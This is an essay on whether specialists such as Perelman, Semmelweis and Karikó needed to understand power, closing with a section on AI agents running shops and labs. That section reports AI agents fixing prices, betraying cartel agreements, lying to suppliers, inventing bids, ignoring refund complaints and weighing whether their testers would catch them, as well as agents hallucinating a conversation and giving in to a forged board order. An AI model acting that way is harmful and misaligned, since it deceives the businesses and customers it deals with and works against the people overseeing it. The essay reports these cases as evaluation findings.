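As a boy in Leningrad, Perelman does seem to have been naive. A review of Masha Gessen's biography *Perfect Rigor* in The New York Review of Books describes how teachers and coaches sheltered him. One of them spent a summer tutoring him in English so he could enter a specialized mathematics school. He seemed oblivious to politics and to Soviet anti-Semitism, although Leningrad University had turned away one of his teachers for being Jewish. Senior mathematicians later helped him get a post at the Steklov Institute and positions abroad. Perelman did not give Gessen an interview, and the book's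 account of all this comes from people around him.

As an adult, Perelman arranged his life so that he needed very little from anyone. In 1995 he turned down several American job offers and returned to the Steklov Institute, where he earned less than $100 a month. He told a friend he had saved enough in the United States to live on for the rest of his life, according to Nasar and Gruber, who interviewed him in St. Petersburg for *Manifold Destiny* (2006).

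Perelman was working on the Poincaré conjecture, which is that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a sphere, possibly stretched or squashed, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Richard Hamilton, an American mathematician, had found a way of smoothing out a space, but got stuck on places where the process breaks down. Perelman wrote to him in 1996, hoping to collaborate, and got no answer. In November 2002 Perelman posted the first part of a proof online without showing it to anyone first, and emailed a summary to about a dozen mathematicians. In April 2003 he began a month of lectures in the United States. By mid-July he had posted the rest of the proof, but he never sent the proof to a journal.

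Bruce Kleiner and John Lott at the University of Michigan checked Perelman's proof step by step, and so did John Morgan and Gang Tian. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, supported both teams. In September 2004 Tian wrote to Perelman that the proof was all right, and Perelman didn't reply. He told Nasar and Gruber that he had stayed away because it was important to him not to influence the process, which means he knew that he could.

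In June 2006 two former students of the Harvard mathematician Shing-Tung Yau published a paper of more than 300 pages in a journal he co-edited, under a title that included the words "A Complete Proof" of the conjecture. Nasar and Gruber's *Manifold Destiny* reports that the journal's editorial board had three days to comment but did not receive the paper. Other experts found nothing significantly new in it, and the two later changed the title and toned down their claim. Yau objected to how *Manifold Destiny* portrayed him and threatened to sue. Columbia Magazine's *Holes in the Argument* reports that Hamilton supported him and called the treatment unfair. *Manifold Destiny* is therefore more reliable evidence of Perelman's views than of who behaved badly.

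Perelman refused three prizes. In 1996 he told the European Mathematical Society that he would make an unpleasant scene if it gave him a prize, apparently because he thought his work was incomplete and the judges were unqualified. In 2006 he refused the Fields Medal because he thought a correct proof needed no other recognition. In 2010 he refused the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize, objecting to the "unjust" decisions of the organized mathematical community (Associated Press, 2010). He considered Hamilton's contribution as great as his own.

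### Naive about power, or indifferent to it?

Someone who is naive about power doesn't know who controls what, or what would happen if that changed, while someone who is indifferent to it may know this and not care to use it. The two can look the same from outside, because neither lobbies for grants or attends award ceremonies. Only a naive person can be evidence against the necessity hypothesis, since an indifferent one may have the understanding of power that the work supposedly requires.

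By 2006 Perelman was not naive about how his profession worked. He said that most mathematicians were more or less honest but tolerated those who weren't, and that the profession isolated people like him instead of people who broke its ethical standards. While he was little noticed, he could either make a fuss about this or be treated as a "pet". The prospect of a Fields Medal made him too conspicuous to stay silent, so he quit. When Nasar and Gruber asked whether withdrawing would cost him any influence over the field, he answered angrily, "I am not a politician!" But he had thought about his own standing, what he could do with it, and what would follow if he spoke out or kept quiet, which is closer to a general model of power than anything in the records of chief executives' days.

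His account may make the decision sound more reasoned than it was. Gessen suggests that Perelman has trouble imagining other people's points of view. If so, his picture of the profession could be detailed and still wrong. But he didn't need to understand the politics of mathematics to complete the proof.

Ramanujan cared about getting support and wasn't naive about it, although he hardly cared whether anyone borrowed his ideas. Erdős was plainly indifferent to money, but we can't say whether he was also naive.

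### Why mathematics suits such people

Mathematics costs little to do. Perelman could live on his savings while he worked, but the head of a hormone laboratory could not work that way. Ramanujan's scholarship and a further £60 from Trinity College gave him a total of £310 a year. After setting aside £50 for his family in India, he could still save a good deal.

A mathematician can also let strangers check the work. Someone who doubts an experiment may need to visit the laboratory, but Tian and Morgan could work through Perelman's argument without his help. Checking it still took experts years, and the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly a million dollars to Yau, Hamilton and others to study and apply Perelman's work. People made this effort because the problem was famous. If an equally terse proof had addressed an obscure problem, its author might have had to go looking for readers.

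Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on persuasion. In April 1913 Ramanujan insisted to Hardy that his formula for the primes was right. Hardy admired him and wanted to help, but the formula was still wrong. By contrast, the head of the California laboratory whom Latour describes had to fly to Aberdeen to deal with a skeptic.

Attention and credit do depend on persuasion. An editor returned Ramanujan's first long article more than once because readers couldn't follow it. Mathematicians give credit for filling a real gap in somebody's proof but not for spelling out steps the author skipped, and people can disagree about which has happened, as they did in 2006. Perelman's lectures may have succeeded partly because he didn't mention the Poincaré conjecture. One mathematician thought boasting would have met huge resistance.

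Mathematicians can ignore power, but they don't have to. The geometer Mikhail Gromov, explaining Perelman's refusals, said that great work takes a pure mind that thinks only about mathematics. Yau is a good counterexample. He won a Fields Medal for solving problems that, in one colleague's view, only he could solve at the time. He also discussed rebuilding Chinese science with President Jiang Zemin and persuaded a Hong Kong property developer to help pay for an institute in Beijing.

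### Was the work open-ended?

Proving the Poincaré conjecture was extremely hard but only partly open-ended. Nobody could have given Perelman a list of steps. Hamilton had identified some of the obstacles, but not how to get past them. The goal, however, was exact. The Clay Institute could state in advance that it would award its prize for a proof that appeared in a refereed publication and survived two years of scrutiny. A board of directors can't write a test like that for running a company well.

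Other parts of mathematics have no such test. Hardy sorted the theorems in Ramanujan's first letter into those already known, those that were new but mainly curious, and those that were new and important. Proving a theorem does not show that it is important. Erdős's skill at posing problems was open-ended in the same way, because a good problem leads to further mathematics, and nobody knows in advance which problems will.

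Perelman's proof is the best example of great work done without attention to politics, but it also had the most precisely defined goal of any task discussed here. Building a life in mathematics is a much broader task with no exact goal, and all three men relied on other people for parts of it. So none of them is a clear exception to the necessity hypothesis.

### The people nobody rescued

Ramanujan might have remained almost unknown outside Madras if Hardy had put his letter aside. IMSc's *Baker & Hobson* quotes the novelist C. P. Snow, who wrote that two eminent English mathematicians had returned Ramanujan's manuscripts without comment before Hardy saw any. Hardy's first reaction was boredom and irritation, and Neville recalls that people in Cambridge at first suspected a hoax.

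We know about the specialists whom an intermediary rescued, but rarely about those who found none, so the division of labor looks more dependable than it is. This bias matters less for refuting the necessity hypothesis, since one real exception is enough, however it was found. But it prevents us from estimating how often a brilliant person who ignores money and politics can expect someone else to handle them. Some specialists became famous even though their work stalled for lack of support, but they are also a selected group, because someone eventually recognized what they had done.

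Even after a specialist is rescued, their work can disappear if nobody looks after it. Berndt reports in *How much of Ramanujan's work has been lost?* that at least two pages of Ramanujan's first letter to Hardy are missing. The mathematician G. N. Watson died in 1965, and later that year a visitor to his house found 138 pages of Ramanujan's unpublished results among papers due to be incinerated within days.

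A fair estimate would have to count everyone who asked for help, including those who got no answer. In *Who Was Ramanujan?*, Wolfram describes a steady trickle of messages from strangers who make bold claims about primes or relativity with little support. He puts off reading them but tries to at least skim them, largely because he remembers Ramanujan. Carefully checking a few thousand such messages would give us some idea of how many good mathematicians have written to someone and had no reply.

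## Semmelweis, Karikó and the Bletchley Park codebreakers: good work short of support

Some specialists find enough support to do excellent work, but not enough for the work to have its full effect. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna, worked out in 1847 how to prevent most deaths from childbed fever, an infection that killed women soon after childbirth. Two years later he lost his post, and most doctors still didn't believe him. Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, spent decades in Philadelphia studying the molecule used in two of the first COVID-19 vaccines, but could not win grants for it. In 1941 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where Britain deciphered German messages, had working machines but too few typists. These specialists dealt in very different ways with the people who controlled what they lacked.

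### Two maternity clinics in Vienna

The Vienna General Hospital trained doctors in its First Clinic and midwives in its Second, and childbed fever killed far more women in the First. In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed much the same damage as those of the dead mothers. Semmelweis, the assistant physician in the First Clinic, concluded that doctors and medical students were carrying particles on their hands from corpses to women in labor. Student midwives didn't attend autopsies. In May Semmelweis began making everyone who entered the ward from the autopsy room wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

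Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the First Clinic's death rates from Semmelweis's records.

| Period | What was happening | Deaths | Women admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | Doctors and students did autopsies | 2,117 | 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | Another assistant, Franz Breit, and his students rarely did autopsies | 75 | 1,523 | 4.9% |
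| April 1847 | Semmelweis was back in the post | 57 | 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Handwashing began in the middle of the month | 36 | 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Handwashing continued | 122 | 6,189 | 2.0% |

In 1848, the only full calendar year of handwashing under Semmelweis, 1.3% of mothers died in each clinic. The gap in newborn deaths narrowed too. From 1841 to 1846, 7.6% of newborns died in the First Clinic and 3.8% in the Second, compared with 4.2% and 3.2% in 1848.

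Semmelweis had to correct his method. In October 1847 ward rounds began at the bed of a woman with an infected cancer of the uterus, and 11 of the 12 women the doctors examined after her developed the fever. He realized that living patients could also be a source of infection and made staff disinfect their hands before every examination.

Semmelweis's evidence looks strong today. The day of the week determined which clinic admitted a woman, so the comparison was close to a randomized trial, though healthier women may have avoided the First Clinic because of its reputation. The hospital also used to transfer many sick women out of the First Clinic when the fever was bad, so the clinic's earlier records missed some deaths. Stang and colleagues calculate that transfers could explain the low death rate in 1848 only if the clinic had sent away another 360 women who then died, eight times the deaths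 it recorded.

### The objections of the time

*Semmelweiss* (1910), a review of an early biography, describes Semmelweis as a great discoverer held back by "official prejudice and professional jealousy". Jadraque and Carter (2017) trace the conventional view, that skeptical colleagues pushed him aside, to Semmelweis's own account.

Some of his critics had a reasonable objection. When Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, published the First Clinic's yearly figures in 1849, a Paris medical journal replied that deaths might have fallen for another reason, since epidemics of childbed fever came and went unpredictably. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, argue that this was the main reason doctors rejected the theory, and that it also persuaded Johann Klein, the head of the First Clinic. Klein had some grounds for this view, because the death rate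 had already fallen by more than half in the winter before handwashing began. Semmelweis could explain that fall by the lack of autopsies under Breit, but anyone who expected epidemics to come and go could put both it and the fall after handwashing down to chance.

Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, also doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could kill a patient. Semmelweis couldn't explain how it did, because the germ theory of childbed fever came about 30 years later. In 1849 and 1850 he tried to answer the doubts with experiments on rabbits, but the second series gave ambiguous results.

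Scholars still disagree about how well Semmelweis argued. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, the philosopher Tulodziecki (2013) denies that he was the excellent reasoner others have taken him for, which would make the rejection of his ideas much less puzzling. Kadar and Croft reject the claim that he lost credibility by insisting on two earlier versions of his theory, because they find no evidence that he published either version.

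Semmelweis's delay in publishing made it harder for other doctors to judge the evidence. A friend, Ferdinand von Hebra, announced the discovery in December 1847, before the much better results of 1848. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, think this early report harmed Semmelweis, although Kadar and Croft know of no response to it. Semmelweis did not publish his own full account until 1861, when he wrote that he disliked polemics, had left many attacks unanswered, and had trusted that the truth would win in time. Before then, other people spread the news for him. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a journal notice from January 1852, called his evidence "overwhelming".

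### How Semmelweis lost his post

Semmelweis had allies in Vienna, and one of them may have caused him to lose his job. In 1848 Josef Skoda, a well-known professor, persuaded the medical faculty to set up a commission to examine the handwashing results. The faculty left Klein off the commission, although it would be judging his clinic. Klein, who had good political connections, protested. The ministry intervened, and the commission never began its work.

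Klein refused to extend Semmelweis's appointment when it ended in March 1849. The refusal was unusual, because Klein gave extensions to both Breit and Semmelweis's successor. Lynøe and colleagues suggest that the quarrel over the commission may have influenced it. Semmelweis later asked for data on women who had given birth on the way to the hospital, but did not get them. He left Vienna for Budapest in October 1850. According to *Ignaz Semmelweis*, an essay on whether he was a victim of harassment, he left because he refused to teach only on a dummy.

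Semmelweis eventually attacked his opponents. He called colleagues who rejected his method murderers, and described Friedrich Scanzoni, a professor in Würzburg, as a medical Nero. Stang and colleagues list this offensive style among the reasons he failed to persuade leading obstetricians. But if he really left attacks unanswered until 1861, his insults can't explain why Klein let him go 12 years earlier.

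After Semmelweis left, the First Clinic kept up handwashing only half-heartedly, and its death rate reached 9.1% in 1854. Elsewhere in Europe, many doctors adopted handwashing without accepting his theory. Doctors in the British Isles were already washing their hands because they believed the fever was contagious.

### Karikó's twenty-four years at Pennsylvania

Cells copy instructions from DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), then use the copy to make a protein. Karikó wanted to use laboratory-made mRNA as a medicine, so that a patient's own cells would make the protein the patient needed. The molecule breaks down easily, and most of her colleagues thought the idea was hopeless. She became an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania in 1989, according to the announcement of her Nobel Prize (Nobel Assembly, 2023).

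Karikó's early grant applications all failed, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023), the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, which spoke to eight of her current and former colleagues. Without a first grant, she could not start the cycle of credit. The university demoted her in 1995. A later head of her department met her once a year, listened to her science for a few minutes, and then reminded her of "dollars per net square footage", the grant money she brought in relative to the size of her laboratory.

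She stayed because colleagues kept finding her a position. In 1989 the cardiologist Elliot Barnathan had passed over her application, but she phoned his secretary and asked that he look at it again. In Topol's *Katalin Karikó*, a podcast interview, she says that Barnathan called back within half an hour and hired her after seeing one of her experiments. She believes that he later failed to get tenure because he had stood up for her. When he left in 1997, David Langer, a young neurosurgeon whom she had taught laboratory work when he was a student, persuaded the head of neurosurgery that the department needed a molecular biologist. By her count, that gave her a laboratory and a little money for the next 17 years.

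Karikó's most important collaborator was Drew Weissman, an immunologist she met at a copying machine. Together they found that immune cells treated laboratory-made mRNA as foreign and set off inflammation. Mammals' own mRNA didn't have this effect, and it often carries small chemical changes to its bases, the four units that encode its instructions. Karikó and Weissman tested mRNA with different changes on the cells and found that some versions caused almost no inflammation. They published this in 2005, after *Nature* had turned the paper down, and later showed that the altered mRNA also produced much more protein.

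Hardly anybody noticed the paper. Karikó received two invitations to speak about it in the first two years, then none for the next three. In 2013 she returned to her laboratory to find that the department had packed and moved her belongings. She left for BioNTech, a German company that later developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer. Regulators approved two vaccines that used altered mRNA in December 2020, and in 2023 Karikó and Weissman shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

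Karikó understood how the university worked. Barnathan and Langer told a reporter that she was not naive and knew her ideas meant nothing without money, but that her bluntness may sometimes have hurt her, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was 'not of faculty quality'* (2023). In her memoir she lists what she thought success there required, including flattery and pretending to agree with people, and says these things never interested her. In the terms used for Perelman, she was closer to indifferent than to naive.

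She also ignored some of it on principle. In *Katalin Karikó* (2023), an interview on the Nobel Prize's website, she says people should concentrate on what they can change. In her view, a scientist who notices a colleague being promoted for doing less has already lost some of that concentration. When the university ended her employment, she followed the same principle and put her energy into finding the next place to work. This narrow way of thinking about power was enough to get her from one laboratory to another.

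Other people supplied the rest, and in *Breaking Through*, Karikó (2023) thanks the experts in cardiology, neurosurgery and immunology who let her work beside them. Barnathan and Langer acted as intermediaries and could find her a bench, but they had too little power to protect her from a department head who needed the space.

### A letter to Churchill

On October 21, 1941, the Bletchley Park codebreakers Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry wrote directly to the prime minister. Their text appears in *Letter to Winston Churchill* (2004), with an introduction by Jack Copeland. They worked on Enigma, the German military's main cipher, with electromechanical machines called bombes. Edward Travis, the commander responsible for their teams, had obtained plenty of bombes but couldn't get them enough staff.

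They asked for very little:

| What they needed | What the shortage was doing |
|---|---|
| About 20 untrained clerks for the punched-card section | The section had stopped working nights, which delayed naval keys by at least 12 hours a day |
| About 20 trained typists | Since May, they had been unable to decode all the messages intercepted in the Middle East |
| Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service to test the bombes' results | Codebreakers were doing the testing themselves, though they had been promised help in July |

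They also warned that the army might call up skilled men who worked with the machines.

The codebreakers argued their case cleverly. They opened by reminding Churchill of his first visit to Bletchley, which International Churchill Society (2013) dates to September 6, and saying that they believed he valued their work. They admitted that everyone wanted staff in wartime, but explained that their section was so small that the officials who allocated labor could easily overlook it. They had tried the normal channels for months. They also praised Travis and insisted that they weren't criticizing him, which protected a useful ally from the suspicion that he had failed them.

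The codebreakers did not know who was to blame for the shortage, and told Churchill so. This was a large gap in their understanding of the bureaucracy, but they didn't need to fill it because they knew Churchill could give orders to whoever was responsible. Karikó had nobody like Churchill to write to, since no one person could make funders and journals take an interest in mRNA.

Milner-Barry took the letter to London. Many years later he guessed that the others chose him because he was the easiest to spare. He didn't see Churchill, but an aide promised to deliver the letter. The next day Churchill told his chief military assistant, General Ismay, to give the codebreakers everything they wanted as an extreme priority. According to The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park*, Ismay reported on November 18 that the staff were arriving very quickly, though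 not all were there yet. Milner-Barry remembered that the bombes came faster too, although the letter had not complained about them.

Going over their superiors' heads caused the four minor trouble. It created tension at Bletchley, where people nicknamed them the "wicked uncles", and the head of the organization, Alastair Denniston, made a wry remark to Milner-Barry in a corridor. An ordinary request for typists doesn't involve that risk. To judge it, they had to think about how their superiors would react, so their model of power went slightly beyond the local one they needed to get staff. Still, they were asking a higher authority for help and had no plan to resist it.

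### Making a discovery and getting it used

None of the technical work depended on an understanding of power. Semmelweis compared two clinics and thought about a colleague's autopsy. Karikó and Weissman changed the chemistry of a molecule and measured how cells responded. The codebreakers could already read Enigma messages when they ran out of typists. An understanding of power would have helped get the handwashing adopted, the mRNA research funded, and the codebreaking expanded.

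In practice the two kinds of work overlap. Semmelweis could test handwashing only because his post let him give orders to doctors and students, and he lost access to data when he lost the post. Karikó needed a laboratory to make her discovery. Both researchers needed somebody to provide the conditions for research, but they didn't have to understand how that person had obtained them.

Whether a job requires modeling power therefore depends partly on how broadly the job is defined. Semmelweis found out why women were dying in the First Clinic, but he had barely begun the much more open-ended task of stopping doctors all over Europe from infecting their patients. Most of what remained was persuading people like Klein. His case supports the necessity hypothesis only to the extent that this broader task was part of his job. Even then the support is limited, because many doctors adopted handwashing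 for their own reasons.

### When a shortage makes specialists think about power

The codebreakers left the supply of machines to Travis while it went well. They wrote to Churchill only after a staff shortage had held up their work for months and the usual requests had failed. We can't tell from the letter when they learned how Whitehall worked, and they may have known earlier but had no reason to use that knowledge. Still, the letter shows that people in mainly technical jobs can quickly plan around who controls resources when a shortage blocks a goal they care about. Wanting to decode more messages was enough to make the codebreakers do this, without any ambition for power.

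Karikó responded in a similar but more limited way. When she needed a job, she found out who was hiring and got a second look at her application. She and Weissman later tried to buy the patent on their discovery from the university so they could control how others developed it, but the university sold the rights to a company instead.

Semmelweis's case shows that this response isn't automatic. He met more resistance than the codebreakers did, but at first he responded by experimenting on rabbits and waiting for years. He seems to have understood Klein's scientific objection much better than how to keep Klein's support. A shortage gives specialists a reason to think about power, but they may still believe that good evidence will be enough.

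### Would better politics have changed the outcome?

Any answer is a judgment about events that did not happen. That judgment is easiest for Bletchley, where the codebreakers did act politically and got a quick result. They expected to get their staff eventually even without the letter, but only after losing more months, so the letter probably just brought the staff sooner. That still mattered a lot in a war at sea, where a delay of 12 hours could make a message useless. Writing earlier might have helped even more, since the typing shortage had begun in May, but before September they could not have reminded Churchill of his visit.

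Karikó already understood the university's rules, so a better understanding of politics would probably have changed little for her. Being more willing to play by those rules might have helped. In Times Higher Education's *How academia shunned the science behind the Covid vaccine* (2021), Bart Anderson, who worked with her as a doctoral student, calls her science superb but says she was not a skilled salesman. He is confident that the same ideas would have fared very differently coming from someone with an influential network. Langer thinks there might have been no COVID-19 vaccine if neurosurgery hadn't hired her, but he also says she was going to solve the problem eventually, with him or with someone else.

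More political effort could also have kept Karikó from making the discovery. Many scientists keep their grants by proposing safe, small advances, and if she had done so she might have had a secure career in a different subject. Money alone would not have produced a vaccine either, because she still needed an immunologist to help her with the inflammation, and vaccine makers needed tiny droplets of fat to carry the mRNA into cells. Being better at politics would probably have brought her more staff and earlier attention, but it is much less certain that it would have brought a vaccine sooner.

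Semmelweis might have kept his post if his ally Skoda had found a place for Klein on the commission. The mistake was Skoda's as much as his own, and it shows that a specialist can suffer from an intermediary's poor judgment of power. Semmelweis could also have published the 1848 figures himself and asked doctors to try handwashing whether or not they accepted his explanation. Lynøe and colleagues think that tying the results to a disputed hypothesis increased the resistance. Leaving out the hypothesis would also have spared doctors from admitting that they had been killing their patients. These changes might well have prevented many of the First Clinic's deaths in the 1850s. They would have made less difference to doctors elsewhere who sincerely believed that deaths had fallen by chance, and nobody could yet show them a germ.

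## AI systems as shopkeepers, laboratory heads and hired specialists

Since 2025, companies and researchers have given AI systems jobs like those of the executives, investigators and specialists described above. The systems have run small shops, led a team designing antibody fragments, and completed freelance projects. Whoever sets up an AI system has to decide in advance which parts of the job people will keep, whereas Karikó's colleagues found her laboratory space whenever she needed it. Deciding this beforehand makes it easier to see what the system had to understand about money and politics. Most of the accounts come from the companies that built the systems or the tests, although they report many failures.

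### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, started with a simulation called *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which language models were given $500 and a vending machine to run. Each model had to find wholesalers online, order by email, set prices, instruct a helper program to restock the machine, and pay a $2 daily fee. Backlund and Petersson chose this task partly because many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous involve it acquiring capital. Each model played five times, and its score was the value of its cash and stock at the end. One person who had never seen the task played once, for five hours.

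| Player | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than the person on average but was very unreliable. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI. The Bletchley codebreakers also appealed to a higher authority when the usual channels failed, but they were reporting a real shortage.

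The simulated customers followed a formula and never asked for a discount. Each product had a reference price and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The weather and the day of the week also affected sales. An agent could learn these patterns by watching what sold.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The staff nicknamed it Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered Slack messages from customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

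Claudius lost money. Its biggest loss came from buying many metal cubes, which employees had started requesting as a joke, and selling them for less than it had paid. The real shop differed from the simulation in many ways, so comparing its results with the older model's profits is not a controlled comparison. One obvious difference is that the real shop's customers could talk to the shopkeeper, and many of them immediately tried to make it misbehave.

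### Which mistakes were about people?

Claudius had no competitors, so its mistakes can't show how well an AI system understands rivals. A later simulation, Vending-Bench 2, also tests agents against dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, and in a version called the Arena, several agents compete with one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, performed in both. The table sorts mistakes from the shop and the simulations by what the agent got wrong.

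| What the agent got wrong | Mistake | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where staff could get it free | Claudius |
| Customers | Passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 | Claudius |
| Suppliers | Sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as the model before it | Opus 4.8 |
| Rivals | Kept its Coke well above competitors' prices after sales had stopped | Opus 4.8 |
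| Its bargaining position | Gave discounts and free goods to customers who pressed for them | Claudius |
| Its bargaining position | Threatened to replace the company that restocked the shop | Claudius |
| Records and arithmetic | Quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost | Claudius |
| Records and arithmetic | Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | Claudius |
| Memory or timing | Tried to stock goods before they arrived | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

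Several mistakes could go in more than one row. Claudius sold the cubes at a loss both because it hadn't looked up their cost and because it was eager to satisfy the people asking for them. Its threat to leave Andon Labs followed a conversation it had invented with an employee who didn't exist. Claudius was right that a customer can sometimes pressure a supplier by threatening to leave, but its reason for complaining was imaginary, and it depended on Andon Labs for all its physical work.

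Even falling for a fraudulent supplier may be partly a failure of memory. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 did much better when it spent less effort reasoning. The company suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, forcing it to condense its records more often and lose information. An agent that forgets how a supplier behaved last month may seem unable to judge people. In the original simulation, however, Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns and when memory filled up.

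Claudius also failed to act on facts it could state correctly. An employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. This is not strategic awareness by Carlsmith's definition, which requires a system to use its understanding when it plans. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree, so the discounts may reflect that training more than a lack of understanding.

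### Adding a chief executive

Later in 2025, newer models and help from Anthropic largely ended the shop's loss-making weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic gave Claudius software for tracking customers, showed it what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

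Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. A checklist can replace some understanding of other people, as published bids could have done for the Texas power companies. If Claudius always looks up the cost before quoting a price, its ability to tell when a customer is exaggerating matters less.

Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic made a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive, with the power to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop all of the revenue from those sales. In one message about a sales target, Cash made a subtraction error of about $64. Anthropic thinks the shop may have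 started making money despite Cash's management.

Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. An intermediary can make up for what a specialist doesn't understand only if it understands those things better. Someone who understood money no better than Erdős did could not have looked after his. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work between that agent and Claudius.

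The agents were also easy to fool about who was in charge. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one name. Claudius then announced that a staff member, Mihir, was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. A similar pair of agents ran a machine at *The Wall Street Journal*. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. They also received an official-looking document in which the board suspended Cash's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Cash discussed it with Claudius and accepted the decision, and everything became free.

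Cash seems to have understood correctly that a board can overrule a chief executive, but it did not find out whether the board had really done so. A human executive could have called a director to check. The agents gave up their authority to anyone who claimed to outrank them, which is a serious weakness in a shopkeeper but almost the opposite of the danger that concerns Carlsmith.

### Cartels, threats and a one-cent betrayal

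In the 2026 simulations, some models reasoned about rivals in far more detail. In one contest, three agents each ran a machine and could email one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that they all charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If the three agents keep to the agreement and share the customers equally, each earns

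10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day.

An agent that undercuts the others by a cent gets all the customers and earns

30 × $0.64 = $19.20 a day,

until its rivals respond. Working this out takes only one step of strategic reasoning. But Sol also had to expect that its rivals would accept the offer and keep to it for at least a short time.

Claude models used leverage as well. Opus 4.8 warned a rival that Opus and an ally had deeper reserves and would outlast it in a price war. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that it had a lower quote from someone else. In these few emails and plans, the models reasoned about money, suppliers, rivals and their own leverage, which is much of what a human executive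 has to think about.

Agents that reasoned this way did not reliably make more money. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only agent that proposed fixing prices, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never accepted such a proposal, but it may have understood the offer, since a seller outside a cartel can profit by undercutting it. But Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 won the contest with Sol, finishing with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* calls that a record, and says Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds on the way there. These models differ in many other abilities, so we can't tell from their scores how much the scheming contributed.

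The models often recognized that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to excuse things it had called unethical. The contests are therefore weak evidence of how the models would treat real competitors, but better evidence of what they can represent and use in a plan. Opus 4.8 also considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, and what punishments the simulation might include. A human shopkeeper considering a cartel would worry about regulators in much the same way, but Opus 4.8 was thinking about the people who had built its test, who had no part in the business it was supposed to be running.

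There is less information about real shops. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in offices, with total sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company has since put one agent, Luna, in charge of a store with human employees. Another, Mona, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and closed business deals, according to Distill Intelligence, but lost money on an event it took on for publicity. These sales figures leave out costs, so they do not show whether the businesses are profitable. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of online stores and a supermarket, and notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

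### A laboratory head with no grants to win

An AI system has also led a research project without dealing with funders. Swanson, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described the project in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025). The aim was to find nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, that would attach to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

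The researchers gave a language model the role of principal investigator. It picked a team of other agents, including an immunologist and a computational biologist, and a critic looked for errors. In team meetings, the investigator asked the other agents questions and used their answers to decide what to do next. The agents then worked on separate tasks. They decided to modify four known nanobodies and combined existing software to do it. The human researchers set the goal, gave occasional advice, and made and tested the 92 designs. Two of these attached better to recent variants of the virus and still attached strongly to the original.

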